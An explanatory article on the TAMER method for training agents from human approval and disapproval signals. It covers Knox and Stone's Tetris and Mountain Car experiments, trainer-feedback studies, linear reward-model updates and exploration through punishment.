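# The TAMER framework: learning a model of human reward and acting greedily on it

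## What TAMER is and the problem it addresses

TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement) is a method for teaching a task to an agent (a computer program or robot) through approval and disapproval. A human trainer watches the agent act and signals "good" or "bad", usually with two keys or buttons. The agent uses these signals to build a model that predicts how the trainer would rate any action in any situation, and at each step it takes the action with the highest predicted rating. W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone of the University of Texas at Austin published the method in *TAMER* (2008), with an agent that learned to play Tetris, and described it more fully in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (2009).

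A TAMER agent gives no weight to approval it might earn later, whereas most agents that learn from reward spend much of their effort estimating future reward. TAMER differs from ordinary reinforcement learning in this way because of what a human signal contains.

### Reinforcement learning in a small grid

A robot moves on a grid of squares with a goal in one corner. Its state is the square it is on, and its actions are moving up, down, left or right. A policy is a rule that picks an action for every state, for instance "go right until you reach the wall, then go up". A designer specifies what counts as success by writing a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each state. Here the move that enters the goal earns 1 and every other move earns 0. Reward that is coded into the task like this is called environment reward.

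In reinforcement learning the agent tries actions, observes the reward and adjusts its policy so as to collect more. What it tries to increase is its return, the sum of present and future reward with later reward discounted:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the present action, and the discount factor γ, a number from 0 to 1, sets how much a reward one step later is worth now.

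Suppose the robot is three moves from the goal and γ is 0.9. The shortest route gives rewards of 0, 0 and 1, so its return is 0.9², or 0.81. A route with two wasted moves gives the same 1 on the fifth move, so its return is lower, at 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. At γ = 1, the two routes have the same return. At γ = 0, only the reward for the present move counts, and an agent that acts this way is called myopic. With this reward function, a myopic robot has no basis for choosing a move unless it is already next to the goal, because all four moves are worth 0.

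Agents that look further ahead often learn an action-value function, Q(s, a), which estimates the return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. The whole set-up is called a Markov decision process (MDP). Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, list its parts: the states S, the actions A, a transition function T (the probability that an action in one state leads to another), the reward function R, the discount factor γ and the distribution D of starting states. The grid task is also episodic, so it ends at a terminal state, the goal, and no reward after that counts. A continuing task has no terminal state, so all later reward counts.

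Working out which moves earned the reward is hard. The robot may wander for dozens of steps before it collects its single reward of 1, and only some of those steps helped. Reinforcement learners sort this out through many repetitions, which is fine in a simulator but less acceptable for a self-driving car. Knox and Stone note in the 2009 paper that such a car should not learn to drive by crashing into road barriers.

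### A task without its reward function

People often know which moves are good long before an agent could find out. Knox and Stone's 2009 paper formalizes this situation as an MDP without a reward function, written MDP\R, a notation borrowed from Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng. The agent receives a description of each state and chooses an action. A trainer who understands a predefined performance measure, such as lines cleared in Tetris, watches the agent and occasionally sends a signal. The system turns each signal into a positive or negative number h, the human reward, which correlates with the trainer's assessment of the agent's recent behavior. The agent must learn the best possible policy, as judged by the performance measure, from this information alone.

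The agent has no access to the performance measure. It can try to collect human reward, but the trainer wants the task done well, and collecting more reward does not always mean doing the task better. In their 2014 article, Knox and Stone emphasize this distinction and report many cases in which an agent that maximizes its learning objective performs the task poorly.

Knox and Stone remove the reward function even in Tetris, where it would be easy to keep, so that the trainer alone determines which behaviour is correct. They use environment reward only to score the result. For other tasks, nobody has a good reward function. The 2008 paper gives the example of driving, where one wants to stay on the road, avoid obstacles and keep up speed at the same time. It adds that an agent serving a particular person may have to suit that person's preferences.

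They call this kind of teaching "shaping", after B. F. Skinner's term for training an animal by rewarding closer and closer approximations of a desired behaviour. In reinforcement learning, the word more often refers to adding a supplementary reward to the environment's own, but TAMER does not combine human reward with environmental reward.

In 2009, people could also pass on their knowledge to an agent through advice or demonstration. Advice took the form "in this condition, take that action", but most advice-taking systems required it in a programming or scripting language. Demonstration requires someone who can do the task, and few people can fly a simulated helicopter or steer a robot with more joints than a simple controller can handle. Many more can tell whether the helicopter is flying well. Knox and Stone also argue that judging a task takes less mental effort than doing it, though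 this is an intuition they did not measure. They regard advice and demonstration as complements to TAMER and expect that an ideal agent would combine several of these methods.

### Two premises about what a signal means

In a later robotics paper, *Training a Robot via Human Feedback*, Knox, Stone and Breazeal base TAMER on two claims about trainers. The first is that a trainer evaluating some behaviour has already considered its long-term impact, so her signal carries her full judgement of it. The second is that the signal is delayed only by the time she needs to form and communicate that judgement.

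A trainer now watches the robot on the grid. When the robot is three moves from the goal and steps towards it, she presses the "good" key within a second or so. She does not wait for the robot to arrive, because she can see where the step leads. From her +1, the robot can learn that this first step was good, which a reinforcement learner would have to discover by reaching the goal repeatedly and working backwards. If the robot steps away from the goal, she presses "bad". Environment reward left the myopic robot without guidance on most of the grid, but it can now tell a good move from a bad one wherever the trainer has commented. It does not need to look ahead, because her feedback already takes into account where each move leads.

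This changes the kind of learning problem the agent faces. Suppose the trainer's signals follow some hidden function H, which takes a state and an action and gives a number. Each signal then labels an example: in this state, this action, the answer was h. Fitting a function to labelled examples so that it predicts a number is regression, one of the oldest tasks in statistics and the standard form of supervised learning. The agent looks for an estimate Ĥ that keeps the squared error

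(Ĥ(s, a) − h)²

small over the examples it has seen. Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017), in *Deep TAMER*, start from the same formulation, with a weight on each error for how likely it is that the trainer meant the signal for that particular action.

In Q-learning, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, the agent trains its estimate of Q(s, a) towards the reward it just received plus γ times its own current estimate of the best value available in the next state. Part of the label is therefore the agent's own estimate, which changes as it learns. In TAMER, by contrast, the whole label comes from the trainer. Knox and Stone suspect that trainers raise their standards as the agent improves, which would make H change over time. They had not tested this when they wrote, but they recommend learning methods that can follow such a change.

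Both premises require a task in which the trainer can see the agent's actions and foresee where they lead. The 2009 paper leaves open what to do when part of the behaviour is hidden or its results appear only much later. A trainer who cannot tell a good chess move from a bad one until the game is over could still reward a win, but she would give TAMER very little else to learn from.

### The three modules

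A TAMER agent consists of three parts that pass data from one to the next.

The credit assigner receives the raw signal and determines which behaviour it was about. This is simple in Tetris, because the agent places less than one piece per second and the trainer can respond to each placement. In Mountain Car, a standard test problem in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, the 2009 agent acted about every 150 milliseconds, so it took several more actions before the trainer could press a key. The credit assigner therefore produces labelled examples by spreading the signal over recent state-action pairs according to their credit. A pair's credit is the probability that the trainer meant the signal for it, computed from an assumed distribution of human delays.

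The supervised learner fits Ĥ to those examples. The framework does not prescribe a method for doing this. Knox and Stone's Tetris and Mountain Car agents use linear models. The robot that Knox, Stone and Breazeal trained predicts human reward from the most similar situations it has encountered before, and Warnell and colleagues use a deep neural network. Papers after 2009 often write Ĥ as R̂_H.

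The action selector then uses the model. It computes Ĥ(s, a) for every action available in the current state and takes the largest:

a = argmax Ĥ(s, a)

If the grid robot's model predicts 0.8 for right, 0.3 for up, −0.6 for left and −0.7 for down, the robot goes right. The choice doesn't depend on any reward it might receive from the next square, so the rule is equivalent to reinforcement learning with γ = 0. The loop then repeats from the new state. If the trainer leaves, the agent can use its model of her judgements to keep choosing the actions she would have rated highest.

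### What earlier systems did with the same signal

People had rewarded agents before Knox and Stone introduced TAMER. Stone had worked on Cobot, a software agent in LambdaMOO, a text-based online community. Isbell, Shelton and colleagues describe in *Cobot* how users could reward or punish it with explicit commands, or with gestures the community already used, such as "hug" and "spank", which counted for less. Every few minutes Cobot chose one of nine actions, such as changing the topic, introducing two users or staying silent. Over five months in 2000 it took 63,123 such actions and received 3,171 rewards and punishments from 254 users.

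Cobot credited each signal to its current state and action, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm then passed part of it back to earlier states and actions. In the grid, praise for one move would also raise the value of the moves before it, whatever the trainer thought of them. If the trainer had already considered a move's consequences when judging it, the algorithm would count those consequences twice.

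Cobot learned the preferences of users who had clear ones, but its average reward fell over the five months. Isbell and colleagues conclude that average reward was a poor measure of success, partly because users' tastes drifted and partly because satisfied users stopped giving feedback. This makes it difficult to treat human reward as a quantity to accumulate, because silence can mean that the agent is doing fine.

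Andrea Thomaz and Cynthia Breazeal had a human trainer give reward to a simulated robot in a virtual kitchen. Their agent ran Q-learning with a table of values, and its reward at each step was the sum of human reward and environment reward. Knox and Stone give the discount factors as 0.7 for Cobot and 0.75 for the kitchen, so both systems gave future reward less weight than usual. Designers who code the reward themselves rarely go below 0.9. But neither system used a discount factor of 0, and neither built an explicit model of the trainer's reward.

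In the kitchen study, Thomaz and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, also observed that people used the reward signal both to comment on past actions and to steer the robot towards future ones. A TAMER agent cannot recognize the second use. It would treat a hint about the next action as feedback on the last one, and the regression would learn from a wrong label. Thomaz and Breazeal changed their robot so that it could also take guidance, and its learning improved significantly on several measures.

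### From Tetris to deep networks

The first TAMER agent, in 2008, played Tetris and needed enough time between actions for the trainer to respond to each one. Nine people trained it, four of whom had no background in computer science, and by the third game it cleared about 66 lines on average. Other learning programs eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but only after thousands of games. The 2009 paper added credit assignment for faster tasks and tested it on Mountain Car with nineteen trainers.

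Knox's 2012 dissertation, *Learning from human-generated reward*, defined the teaching problem more generally, with TAMER as one solution, and compared agents that discount future human reward to different degrees. In the robotics paper with Breazeal that followed, Knox taught a wheeled robot named Nexi five behaviours by changing only the feedback and the way he moved an object around the robot. All of these applications described the state with a small set of numbers. Warnell and colleagues used images instead in Deep TAMER, training an agent to play the Atari game Bowling from the pixels on the screen. Their paper appeared as a preprint in September 2017 and in print in 2018.

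Like TAMER, today's training of language models on human judgements involves fitting a reward model to human feedback. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes how developers collect human preference data, fit a reward model to it, and then tune the language model against that reward model with reinforcement learning. A TAMER agent instead takes the action its model rates highest.

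## Collecting feedback from the trainer

The designer of a TAMER agent must first choose how the trainer will give feedback. Knox and Stone used two keyboard keys for both of their 2009 tasks, "p" for positive and "n" for negative. Each press counts as +1 or −1. The trainer can press a key at any time and doesn't have to respond to every action. In Tetris, presses about the same placement add up, so three quick taps of "p" give it a human reward of +3. This lets her express strong approval without a rating scale. In *How humans teach agents* (2012), Knox, Glass and colleagues also used two keys for Tetris but limited the total to between −4 and +4.

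Other signals, such as a spoken "yes" or "no", also work if the system can turn them into numbers. The trainer needs to know that the signal has arrived. Some of the 2009 Tetris trainers ran the program themselves and had to keep a particular window on top, or the agent received no feedback. Knox and Stone stressed this in their emailed instructions and told trainers to check that a number on the screen changed when they pressed a key. Li, Hung and colleagues later built a web version of the game for their own trainers that flashed blue for each positive press and red for each negative one (*Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement in the TAMER Framework*, 2013).

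The trainer also needs to see what the agent is doing. In their notes on building a TAMER agent, Knox and Stone predict that trainers will give better feedback when the agent can show its action or intention than when they see only the resulting changes. In Mountain Car, for example, the car can still be rolling left while it accelerates to the right. Their display has a small bar on the car that shows which way it is accelerating, so the trainer can judge the action itself.

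### Matching the pace to the trainer

The trainer can judge single actions only if the agent acts slowly enough. In Knox and Stone's experience, several seconds between actions is enough and several actions per second is too many, but they did not study where the limit lies. In their notes, they limit the simplest version of TAMER, which applies each signal to the last action, to agents that act at most once per second.

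In Tetris, the trainer has time to respond to each action because an action is the agent's choice of where a piece will land. The program works out the turns and sideways moves needed to get it there. While one piece falls, the trainer can respond to where the previous piece landed. She could not keep up if every turn and sideways move were a separate action.

In Mountain Car, the agent acts about every 150 milliseconds, so a trainer who takes half a second to press a key is about three actions late. Designers can slow down a simulator to give trainers more time, but this may change the character of the task, and it isn't possible with a real helicopter in flight. Knox and Stone let trainers choose the speed of the game in Tetris but fixed it in Mountain Car, because changing it would have made the task harder or easier.

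### What Knox and Stone told their trainers

Knox and Stone asked trainers to aim for the highest environment reward per episode, which meant clearing many lines in Tetris and reaching the hilltop quickly in Mountain Car. They told trainers nothing about the learning algorithm or the features the agent used to describe its state.

Tetris trainers from outside computer science heard their instructions read aloud, while AI students and postdocs received them by email. Knox and Stone told both groups that they could press a key several times for emphasis and could leave any move without feedback, and warned them not to respond to a move before it was complete. The program applies each press to the previous piece, so a trainer who presses "n" while a piece is still heading for a bad spot punishes the placement before it.

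People naturally respond to what they think is about to happen, so a trainer can easily make the mistake of giving feedback on something the agent hasn't done yet. Knox, Fasel and Stone (2009), in *Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents*, describe a dog owner who shouts "No!" when her dog stares at a cupcake. She doesn't mind the staring but expects the dog to eat the cupcake next. They also cite Thomaz and Breazeal's kitchen study, in which 15 of 18 trainers rewarded the agent for an empty bowl or tray that it had never handled.

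Knox and Stone gave the Tetris trainers two suggestions about strategy. If the agent had a habit they disliked, they should punish anything related to it. If it wasn't doing something they wanted, they could punish more often and reward less often until it did, and then reward that action heavily. This may help a trainer when the agent is stuck in a pattern of behavior, but it complicates the regression. The model assumes one underlying rating for each state and action, but a trainer may punish a mediocre placement while she waits for a better one and ignore the same placement later.

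Before training Mountain Car agents, the AI students and postdocs had to drive the car themselves until they had a clear idea of the fastest way up. Knox and Stone worried that trainers would settle for an agent that was "good enough", and someone who has never driven the car well may not notice how slow the agent is. They told these trainers to respond consistently and immediately, and said that more frequent feedback generally helps, up to a point. After training, the trainers ran the agent at high speed for 50 episodes to see whether it ever got stuck. If it did, they slowed it down, punished it and watched another 50 episodes.

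Trainers also needed practice at judging an agent with two keys. In Tetris, Knox and Stone reported only each person's third run. In Mountain Car, everyone trained three agents, and the first counted as practice. Knox and Stone told these trainers to expect to improve as they went. Each run started with a new agent, so any benefit of practice came from the trainer's improvement.

The emailed Tetris instructions also offered a prize of vodka or a meal for training the best player. Knox and Stone's results therefore come from people who had coaching, practice and, in some cases, an extra incentive. Developers whose users will have none of these should expect weaker results.

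### When trainers stop responding

A Tetris run lasted ten games, but most trainers had stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth. Some were satisfied with the agent, and most said they did not think they could train it to play better. Under the emailed instructions, trainers could speed up the game and stop responding if the agent became so good that training was boring.

From the sixth game on, most agents played with a model that no longer changed, so the later games are weak evidence about continued training. Several earlier Tetris programs had got worse after reaching their peak. Knox and Stone report that theirs did not, but they acknowledge that this claim rests on training by one of them, because the other trainers usually stopped too soon to test it.

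Some researchers on the 2012 study suspected that trainers stop giving feedback early because they know they are teaching. A trainer who only wants a competent agent has little reason to continue once it looks competent, but someone reviewing its performance might comment on every move. If they are right, hiding from trainers that the agent is learning might produce a better agent.

Knox and colleagues tested this with undergraduates at the University of Texas at Austin. They told 27 students that the agent would learn from their feedback and asked another 30 to critique what the students believed was a recording. Both groups were training an agent. After every 80 placements, the researchers saved a copy of the agent's model, and they later tested each copy over 20 games without further learning.

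Over 720 placements, the groups did not differ significantly in how often they gave feedback or in how many lines their agents cleared. A small study can miss a real difference, so the researchers also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit "no difference" with how well they fit a range of possible differences. The data favoured "no difference" by 4.67 to 1 for the frequency of feedback and by 4.28 to 1 for performance. Researchers commonly treat a ratio above 3 as substantial evidence. The study therefore gives builders no reason to deceive their trainers.

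### Agents that misbehave when the trainer goes quiet

Knox and colleagues then tried to get more feedback by changing the agent's behaviour. They reasoned that a trainer who had stopped giving feedback might start again if the agent began to play badly. They call this "misbehaviour", meaning that the agent deliberately takes an action its model rates below the best available.

The agent kept a running measure of how often the trainer had recently responded:

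frequency = a / b

At each step, the program multiplied both a and b by 0.2. It then added 1 to b, and also added 1 to a if the trainer had given feedback. This put most of the weight on the latest placement. If the trainer had been responding every time, the frequency was 1, but a single silence reduced it to 0.2. The agent then chose at random among five placements from its ranking: the best, the second best, one a quarter of the way down, the middle one and the worst. It was generally more likely to choose a bad one when the frequency was lower.

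Thirty trainers had an agent that reacted to their silence in this way, and 19 had an ordinary TAMER agent. Another 30 had an agent that misbehaved according to how often a trainer in the reactive group gave feedback, regardless of how often they gave it themselves. This let the researchers separate the effect of bad moves in general from the effect of bad moves made in response to a trainer's silence.

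Misbehaviour did not significantly change how often trainers gave feedback across the full sample. Knox and colleagues then looked only at trainers whose agents had learned to clear more than 10 lines per game, because misbehaviour is hard to notice in an agent that plays badly anyway. In this smaller sample, the 10 trainers with reactive agents gave feedback more often than the 16 with ordinary agents, but the difference was only marginally significant (p < 0.1). Knox and colleagues conclude that misbehaviour can increase feedback, but their conclusion depends on a small group selected after the fact.

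The effect on the learned policy was clearer, and it was harmful. Ordinary agents cleared significantly more lines than the reactive agents (p = 0.015) and the agents that followed another trainer's frequency (p = 0.024). In the test games, all the agents took the actions their models rated highest, so the misbehaving agents must have learned worse models.

Knox and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. First, examples from bad moves may have taught the model to tell mediocre placements from terrible ones, when it needed to tell the best few apart. A simple linear model may even become less accurate about good moves as it fits the bad ones. Second, the trainers may have become frustrated and given worse feedback. The researchers propose relabelling the same placements with a fixed rating function to test these explanations, but they did not do this in the study.

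Results also varied widely between trainers. After 720 placements, 23 of the 79 agents cleared no more than one line per game, while 47 cleared more than 100. Most of these agents misbehaved during training, so the failure rate may not apply to ordinary TAMER. Still, a builder who looks only at the average could miss a large group of people for whom training did not work.

The wording of the instructions also seems to affect how much feedback trainers give. In the critique experiment, Knox and colleagues asked people to press a key if the agent made a good or bad move. In the later misbehaviour experiment, they asked people to press a key if they felt it was necessary to reward or punish the agent. Trainers with ordinary agents gave less feedback under the new wording than the comparable group had under the old one. The researchers did not randomly assign people to the two wordings, but a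 builder who wants frequent feedback would do well to ask for it explicitly.

### Showing the trainer a score

Li and colleagues changed what the trainer saw, but not how the agent behaved. They recruited 70 people from more than ten countries to train Tetris agents in a web browser, as often as they liked over seven days. They analysed data from 51 participants, after excluding people who never started or who trained several agents by mistake. Sixteen of the 51 saw only the game, and the others also saw a bar chart above it.

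For 16 trainers, the chart showed how many lines the agent had cleared in each game. For the remaining 19, it showed the agent's "uncertainty" about each placement, which Li and colleagues calculated as

U = 0.55d₁ + 0.30d₂ + 0.15d₃

Here d₁, d₂ and d₃ are the distances from the current board to the three most similar boards on which the trainer had given feedback. The distances are based on features such as column heights and the number of holes. The agent is "certain" if the trainer has given feedback on similar boards before, whether or not that feedback was good. The learning algorithm did not use this measure of certainty.

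Both charts kept people training for longer and led them to give more feedback:

| What the trainer saw | Trainers | Key presses compared with game only | Placements during training compared with game only | Final lines per game |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Game only | 16 | – | – | 926.5 |
| Game and past scores | 16 | 165% more | 565% more | 1,241.8 |
| Game and uncertainty | 19 | 390% more | 274% more | 645.1 |

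The increases in key presses were significant for both the score chart (p = 0.034) and the uncertainty chart (p = 0.016). These are one-tailed tests, which can detect a difference only in the predicted direction. A two-tailed test would double the p-values, raising the score chart's above the usual threshold of 0.05. The increase in placements with the score chart would still be significant, but the increase with the uncertainty chart was not significant even on a one-tailed test (p = 0.076).

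The evidence about the learned policies is much weaker. Li and colleagues write in their abstract that the agent's performance increased only when trainers saw its scores. The agent did perform better with the score chart than with the game alone (p = 0.267) and worse with the uncertainty chart (p = 0.24), but neither difference was significant. The study supports showing trainers a score to keep them involved, but it doesn't establish that this produces a better agent.

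Li and colleagues attribute the pattern to the idea that "you get what you measure". People who saw the agent's score tried to raise it, and people who saw its uncertainty tried to lower it. Any key press would lower the uncertainty, because even careless feedback counts as feedback on a similar board. The trainers who saw the uncertainty chart gave feedback on a wider range of boards, including many with a stack that was high in the middle, where the researchers doubt that feedback was useful. Within this group, those who concentrated their feedback on fewer kinds of board trained better agents.

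Li, Whiteson and colleagues (2015) tested this explanation in a simulation, reported in *Using informative behavior to increase engagement while learning from human reward*, a longer article on the same experiment. They took the feedback of trainers who had seen only the game and added random positive or negative signals to some of the placements those trainers had given no feedback on. With signals added to 25% of these placements, the retrained agents had about the same performance and average uncertainty as the agents trained by people who had seen the uncertainty chart.

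The match worsened over time. After the first 400 placements, a rate of 50% fitted the uncertainty data better, which might mean that trainers became more careless once the agent had stopped improving. The simulation shows that random feedback could account for the lower scores, but not whether trainers were really pressing keys at random. This explanation also presupposes a drop in performance, which the original experiment did not establish.

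### Do trainers raise their standards?

Additional feedback may also be less useful if its meaning changes during training. Knox and Stone suspect that trainers expect more as the agent improves, because people train animals this way. In the 2009 paper on design principles, Knox and colleagues imagine a trainer teaching a dog to jump and touch a coloured circle on a wall. At first she rewards the dog for approaching the wall. Once it does this reliably, she saves her larger rewards for touching the wall, and later for touching it higher up.

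A trainer may reward the same behavior differently as training goes on. For example, a Tetris placement that earns +2 in the first game might earn nothing in the fourth. Her early signals would then no longer match what she wants.

Knox and colleagues' main evidence for this conjecture is Cobot, whose users gave less and less feedback even as it learned their preferences. But a trainer whose standards never change will also press fewer keys if she gets bored or is satisfied with the agent, as the Tetris trainers show. The 2012 study also cites Kim and colleagues' observation that people who teach a robot by talking to it change what they say depending on how it has performed so far. This suggests people take the learner's progress into account, but it doesn't show that they reward the same action less.

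A trainer's standards could also fall. Knox and colleagues note that trainers usually accept a range of policies as good enough, and that this range may widen when a trainer gets bored and narrow when the agent does better than expected. To find out which happens, a researcher would have to compare the same trainer's feedback on similar placements early and late in training.

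## Fitting the reward model and acting on it

Once the program has turned the trainer's key presses into a number, the agent uses that number to improve its estimate Ĥ and then chooses its next action. Knox and Stone describe both steps in Algorithm 1 of their 2009 paper. The algorithm is for tasks slow enough that each signal clearly belongs to the last action.

In simplified notation, Algorithm 1 looks like this:

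```
start with an untrained model and f = 0
repeat at every time step:
    h = human reward since the previous time step
    if h is not 0:
        error = h − the model's prediction for f
        update the model using f and the error
    s = the current state
    a = the action with the highest predicted reward in s
    f = the features of s and a
    take action a
    wait for the next time step
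```

The features in f are numbers that describe a state and an action. At the start of each pass, f still describes the last action the agent took. If the trainer has responded to that action, the agent subtracts the model's predicted reward from h to get the error. A positive error means the trainer liked the action more than the model predicted. The agent corrects the model before it chooses again, so one key press can change its next choice.

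The agent skips the update when h is 0, because the trainer may be distracted or may have left, satisfied with what she saw. If the agent treated silence as a rating of 0, it would gradually lose what she had taught it. For example, if each update moved a prediction a fifth of the way towards the new rating, ten silent steps would reduce a prediction of 1 to about 0.11.

Knox and Stone's 2008 Tetris agent runs the same loop with a lag of one placement. By the time the trainer responds to a placement, the agent has already decided where the next piece will go, so it can repeat a bad move once before the punishment for the first one takes effect.

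### The linear model and its update

The linear model in Knox and Stone's agents multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results:

Ĥ(s, a) = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ

The weights start at 0. After each signal, the agent changes every weight by

wᵢ ← wᵢ + α × error × fᵢ

where α is the step size, a small positive number that the designer picks. This is gradient descent: it moves the weights in the direction that reduces the squared error fastest. A feature with a value of 0 keeps its old weight, and features with larger values have their weights changed more.

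Suppose a Tetris agent uses only two features, the change in the number of holes and the change in the height of the tallest column. A hole is an empty cell with a block somewhere above it. The agent places a piece that creates one hole and raises the tallest column by two rows, and the trainer presses "n". The reward model predicted 0, so the error is −1. With a step size of 0.1, the weight for holes becomes −0.1 and the weight for height becomes −0.2.

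The next piece can go in two places. One adds a row to the tallest column and makes no hole, so its predicted reward is −0.2. The other makes a hole but doesn't change the height, so its predicted reward is −0.1. The agent chooses the second because its predicted reward is higher. If the trainer was objecting to holes, she has to punish this kind of placement twice more before the agent avoids it. The weight for holes goes from −0.1 to −0.19 and then to −0.271, which is below −0.2.

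The update changed the height weight more only because height had the larger value. If the designer had halved all the height values, both weights would have become −0.1, and the agent would have immediately chosen the placement without the hole. Knox and Stone found that agents performed better when the features had roughly similar ranges. They think this is because TAMER learns in small steps from few examples, so it has little chance to correct an imbalance.

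The same weights also apply to placements the trainer has never seen. A placement that clears a line and lowers the tallest column by one row now has a predicted reward of +0.2, although she has never praised one. This generalization lets a person train a Tetris agent in a few games, despite the enormous number of possible boards.

### Features for Tetris and Mountain Car

The 2008 Tetris agent describes a board by the heights of its ten columns, the height of the tallest, the nine height differences between neighbouring columns and the number of holes. Knox and Stone give the total as 22 features but list only 21. The missing one may be a constant, which would make no difference to this agent.

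To describe a placement, the agent calculates the board's features before and after it and takes the difference. The "after" board has the piece in place and any full lines removed, but the next piece has not yet appeared. The agent therefore represents an action entirely by its effect on the board and needs no separate encoding for a move such as "rotate twice and drop in column four".

The subtraction doesn't affect which placement the agent ranks highest, because all the options start from the same board and the same amount comes off each prediction. It does affect what the agent learns. Suppose the trainer praises a sensible placement on a messy board with 15 holes. If the agent used the resulting board's features directly, the praise would increase the weight for holes, and the agent would begin to favour them. With differences, a placement that adds no holes leaves that weight unchanged.

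This approach requires the agent to know what each action will do. In Tetris the program can calculate the result exactly. When an action can have several outcomes, Knox and Stone suggest averaging the features of the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities. An agent that doesn't know these probabilities could learn them. Knox and Stone expect small errors to do little harm because the agent looks only one step ahead.

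Mountain Car has two state variables, the car's position and its velocity, and three actions: accelerate left, accelerate right or do neither. A linear model that used position and velocity directly would be too crude, since it could only make predictions that rise or fall steadily with each variable. Knox and Stone instead used Gaussian radial basis functions, which are smooth bumps centred on different combinations of position and velocity. The value of each feature is

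f = exp(−d² / 2σ²)

where d is the distance from the car's current state to the centre of the bump and σ is the bump's width. The feature is 1 at the centre, about 0.61 one width away and about 0.14 two widths away. When the trainer responds to an action, the update mainly changes the weights of the nearby bumps, so the agent learns about similar positions and speeds but hardly about distant ones.

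*Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning* (Knox and Stone, 2010) describes a reinforcement learner on the same task that uses three grids of these bumps, one for each action. With separate grids, punishing the car for accelerating left doesn't directly change the prediction for accelerating right.

The reward model needs some information about the action. Knox and colleagues report in their paper on design principles that a model based on the state alone produced no appreciable learning. With such a model, the trainer's feedback would have to rank all the states correctly, whereas with a model that includes actions, it only has to rank the best action highest in each state.

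### Following a trainer whose standards change

If a trainer raises her standards, the model needs to give her recent feedback more weight. The gradient update does this automatically, because each new signal moves the prediction part of the way towards the latest rating and shrinks the influence of all earlier ratings.

Suppose the prediction for an action starts at zero, and each signal moves it a fifth of the way toward that signal's value. After the trainer has praised the action ten times with +1, the prediction is about 0.89. If she then raises her standards and starts punishing the action with −1, the prediction falls below zero after three punishments, whereas an average of all her ratings would take eleven.

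How quickly old feedback fades depends on both the step size and the features. For an action with the same features as before, each signal closes this fraction of the gap between the prediction and the rating:

α × (f₁² + f₂² + … + fₙ²)

Knox and Stone suggest a step size of 0.01 or less. If the squares of the features add up to 20, a step size of 0.01 closes a fifth of the gap between the prediction and the trainer's signal, as in the example. If they add up to 1, it closes only a hundredth, and the agent would need ten punishments to undo the ten praises, which is hardly faster than a plain average. A designer who wants the agent to keep up with a changing trainer therefore has to check how far a typical signal moves a prediction, not just the step size.

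Unlike some TAMER agents, Knox and colleagues' robot, Nexi, gives old feedback as much weight as recent feedback. It predicts the reward for an action by averaging the ratings from the most similar situations in which it took that action, weighted by how similar each situation is. If the trainer changed her mind about an action, her old ratings would keep affecting the prediction until she had given enough new ones in similar situations.

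### Why the ranking is enough

With small steps and a few hundred signals, Ĥ may never reach the values of the trainer's own function H. It doesn't have to, because the agent only compares the predictions for different actions in the same state. Knox and Stone state the condition for any two actions a₁ and a₂:

Ĥ(s, a₁) > Ĥ(s, a₂) if and only if H(s, a₁) > H(s, a₂)

If the trainer would give two actions +2 and +1, predictions of 0.3 and 0.1 lead to the same choice as the correct values. An agent that always takes the action with the highest predicted reward only needs the best action to be ranked first, so mistakes in the order of the other actions make no difference. Trainers also usually accept a range of policies, so the agent may satisfy a trainer without matching any single ideal ranking.

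But small steps can also produce the wrong ranking. Suppose the trainer rates one action +1 and another +2, and each signal again closes a fifth of the gap between the prediction and the rating. After five signals for the first action and one for the second, the predictions are 0.67 and 0.4. The agent takes the worse action because the trainer has rated it more often. While predictions are still far from their final values, they reflect both how highly the trainer rates an action and how often she has rated it.

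### Exploring through punishment

A reinforcement learner has to try actions that look inferior, in case one of them is better. A common method, ε-greedy, takes a random action some small fraction of the time. Knox and Stone's TAMER agents are instead fully greedy, always taking the action with the highest predicted human reward. The trainer can still make them explore by punishing the actions they choose.

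Suppose an agent has two actions, A and B, in a single state. Each action has its own weight and a single feature equal to 1, the step size is 0.2, and both predictions start at 0. The agent breaks the tie at random and takes A. The trainer wants B, so she presses "n". The error is −1, and the prediction for A falls to −0.2. The prediction for B is still 0, so the agent takes B next.

If the trainer dislikes B too, she can punish it and the agent will move on again, until it reaches an action she likes. Knox and Stone found this sufficient in Tetris and Mountain Car, but their 2009 experiments didn't include a TAMER agent that explored in another way, so they don't show whether greedy choice was best.

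The method depends on the trainer punishing actions that are merely acceptable. Suppose A is mediocre but better than nothing, and the trainer praises it three times. She then decides that the agent should be doing something better and starts punishing it:

| Signal for A | Error | New prediction for A | Prediction for B | Next action |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|:---:|
| +1 | 1.000 | 0.200 | 0 | A |
| +1 | 0.800 | 0.360 | 0 | A |
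| +1 | 0.640 | 0.488 | 0 | A |
| −1 | −1.488 | 0.190 | 0 | A |
| −1 | −1.190 | −0.048 | 0 | B |

While the trainer is praising action A, the agent never tries B, however good B is. After her first punishment, it takes A again, and it switches only after the second. A trainer who expects an immediate response might conclude that the agent isn't learning.

More praise would not make A much harder to dislodge. With ratings of +1, A's prediction can never exceed 1, and even at that value four punishments are enough to make the agent switch. The problem is more serious if the trainer never punishes A. If she stops responding, the agent makes no updates and keeps taking A indefinitely. If she praises A less often, A's prediction stays positive while B's stays at 0, so the agent still chooses A.

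This may well happen with real trainers. Knox and colleagues note in their 2012 study that Thomaz and Breazeal's trainers gave more reward than punishment. Knox and Stone advise trainers to punish more and praise less until the agent does the right thing, which keeps the predictions for mediocre actions low enough for the agent to try others. When the agent tries B, three quick taps of "p" would raise the prediction for B from 0 to 0.6, above the 0.488 that A reached after three separate praises.

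Tetris probably makes this problem less severe. Each new piece brings a different set of placements, so the agent can't repeat the same move forever. It can still get stuck in a style of play, such as building flat stacks when the trainer would prefer to leave a gap for long pieces.

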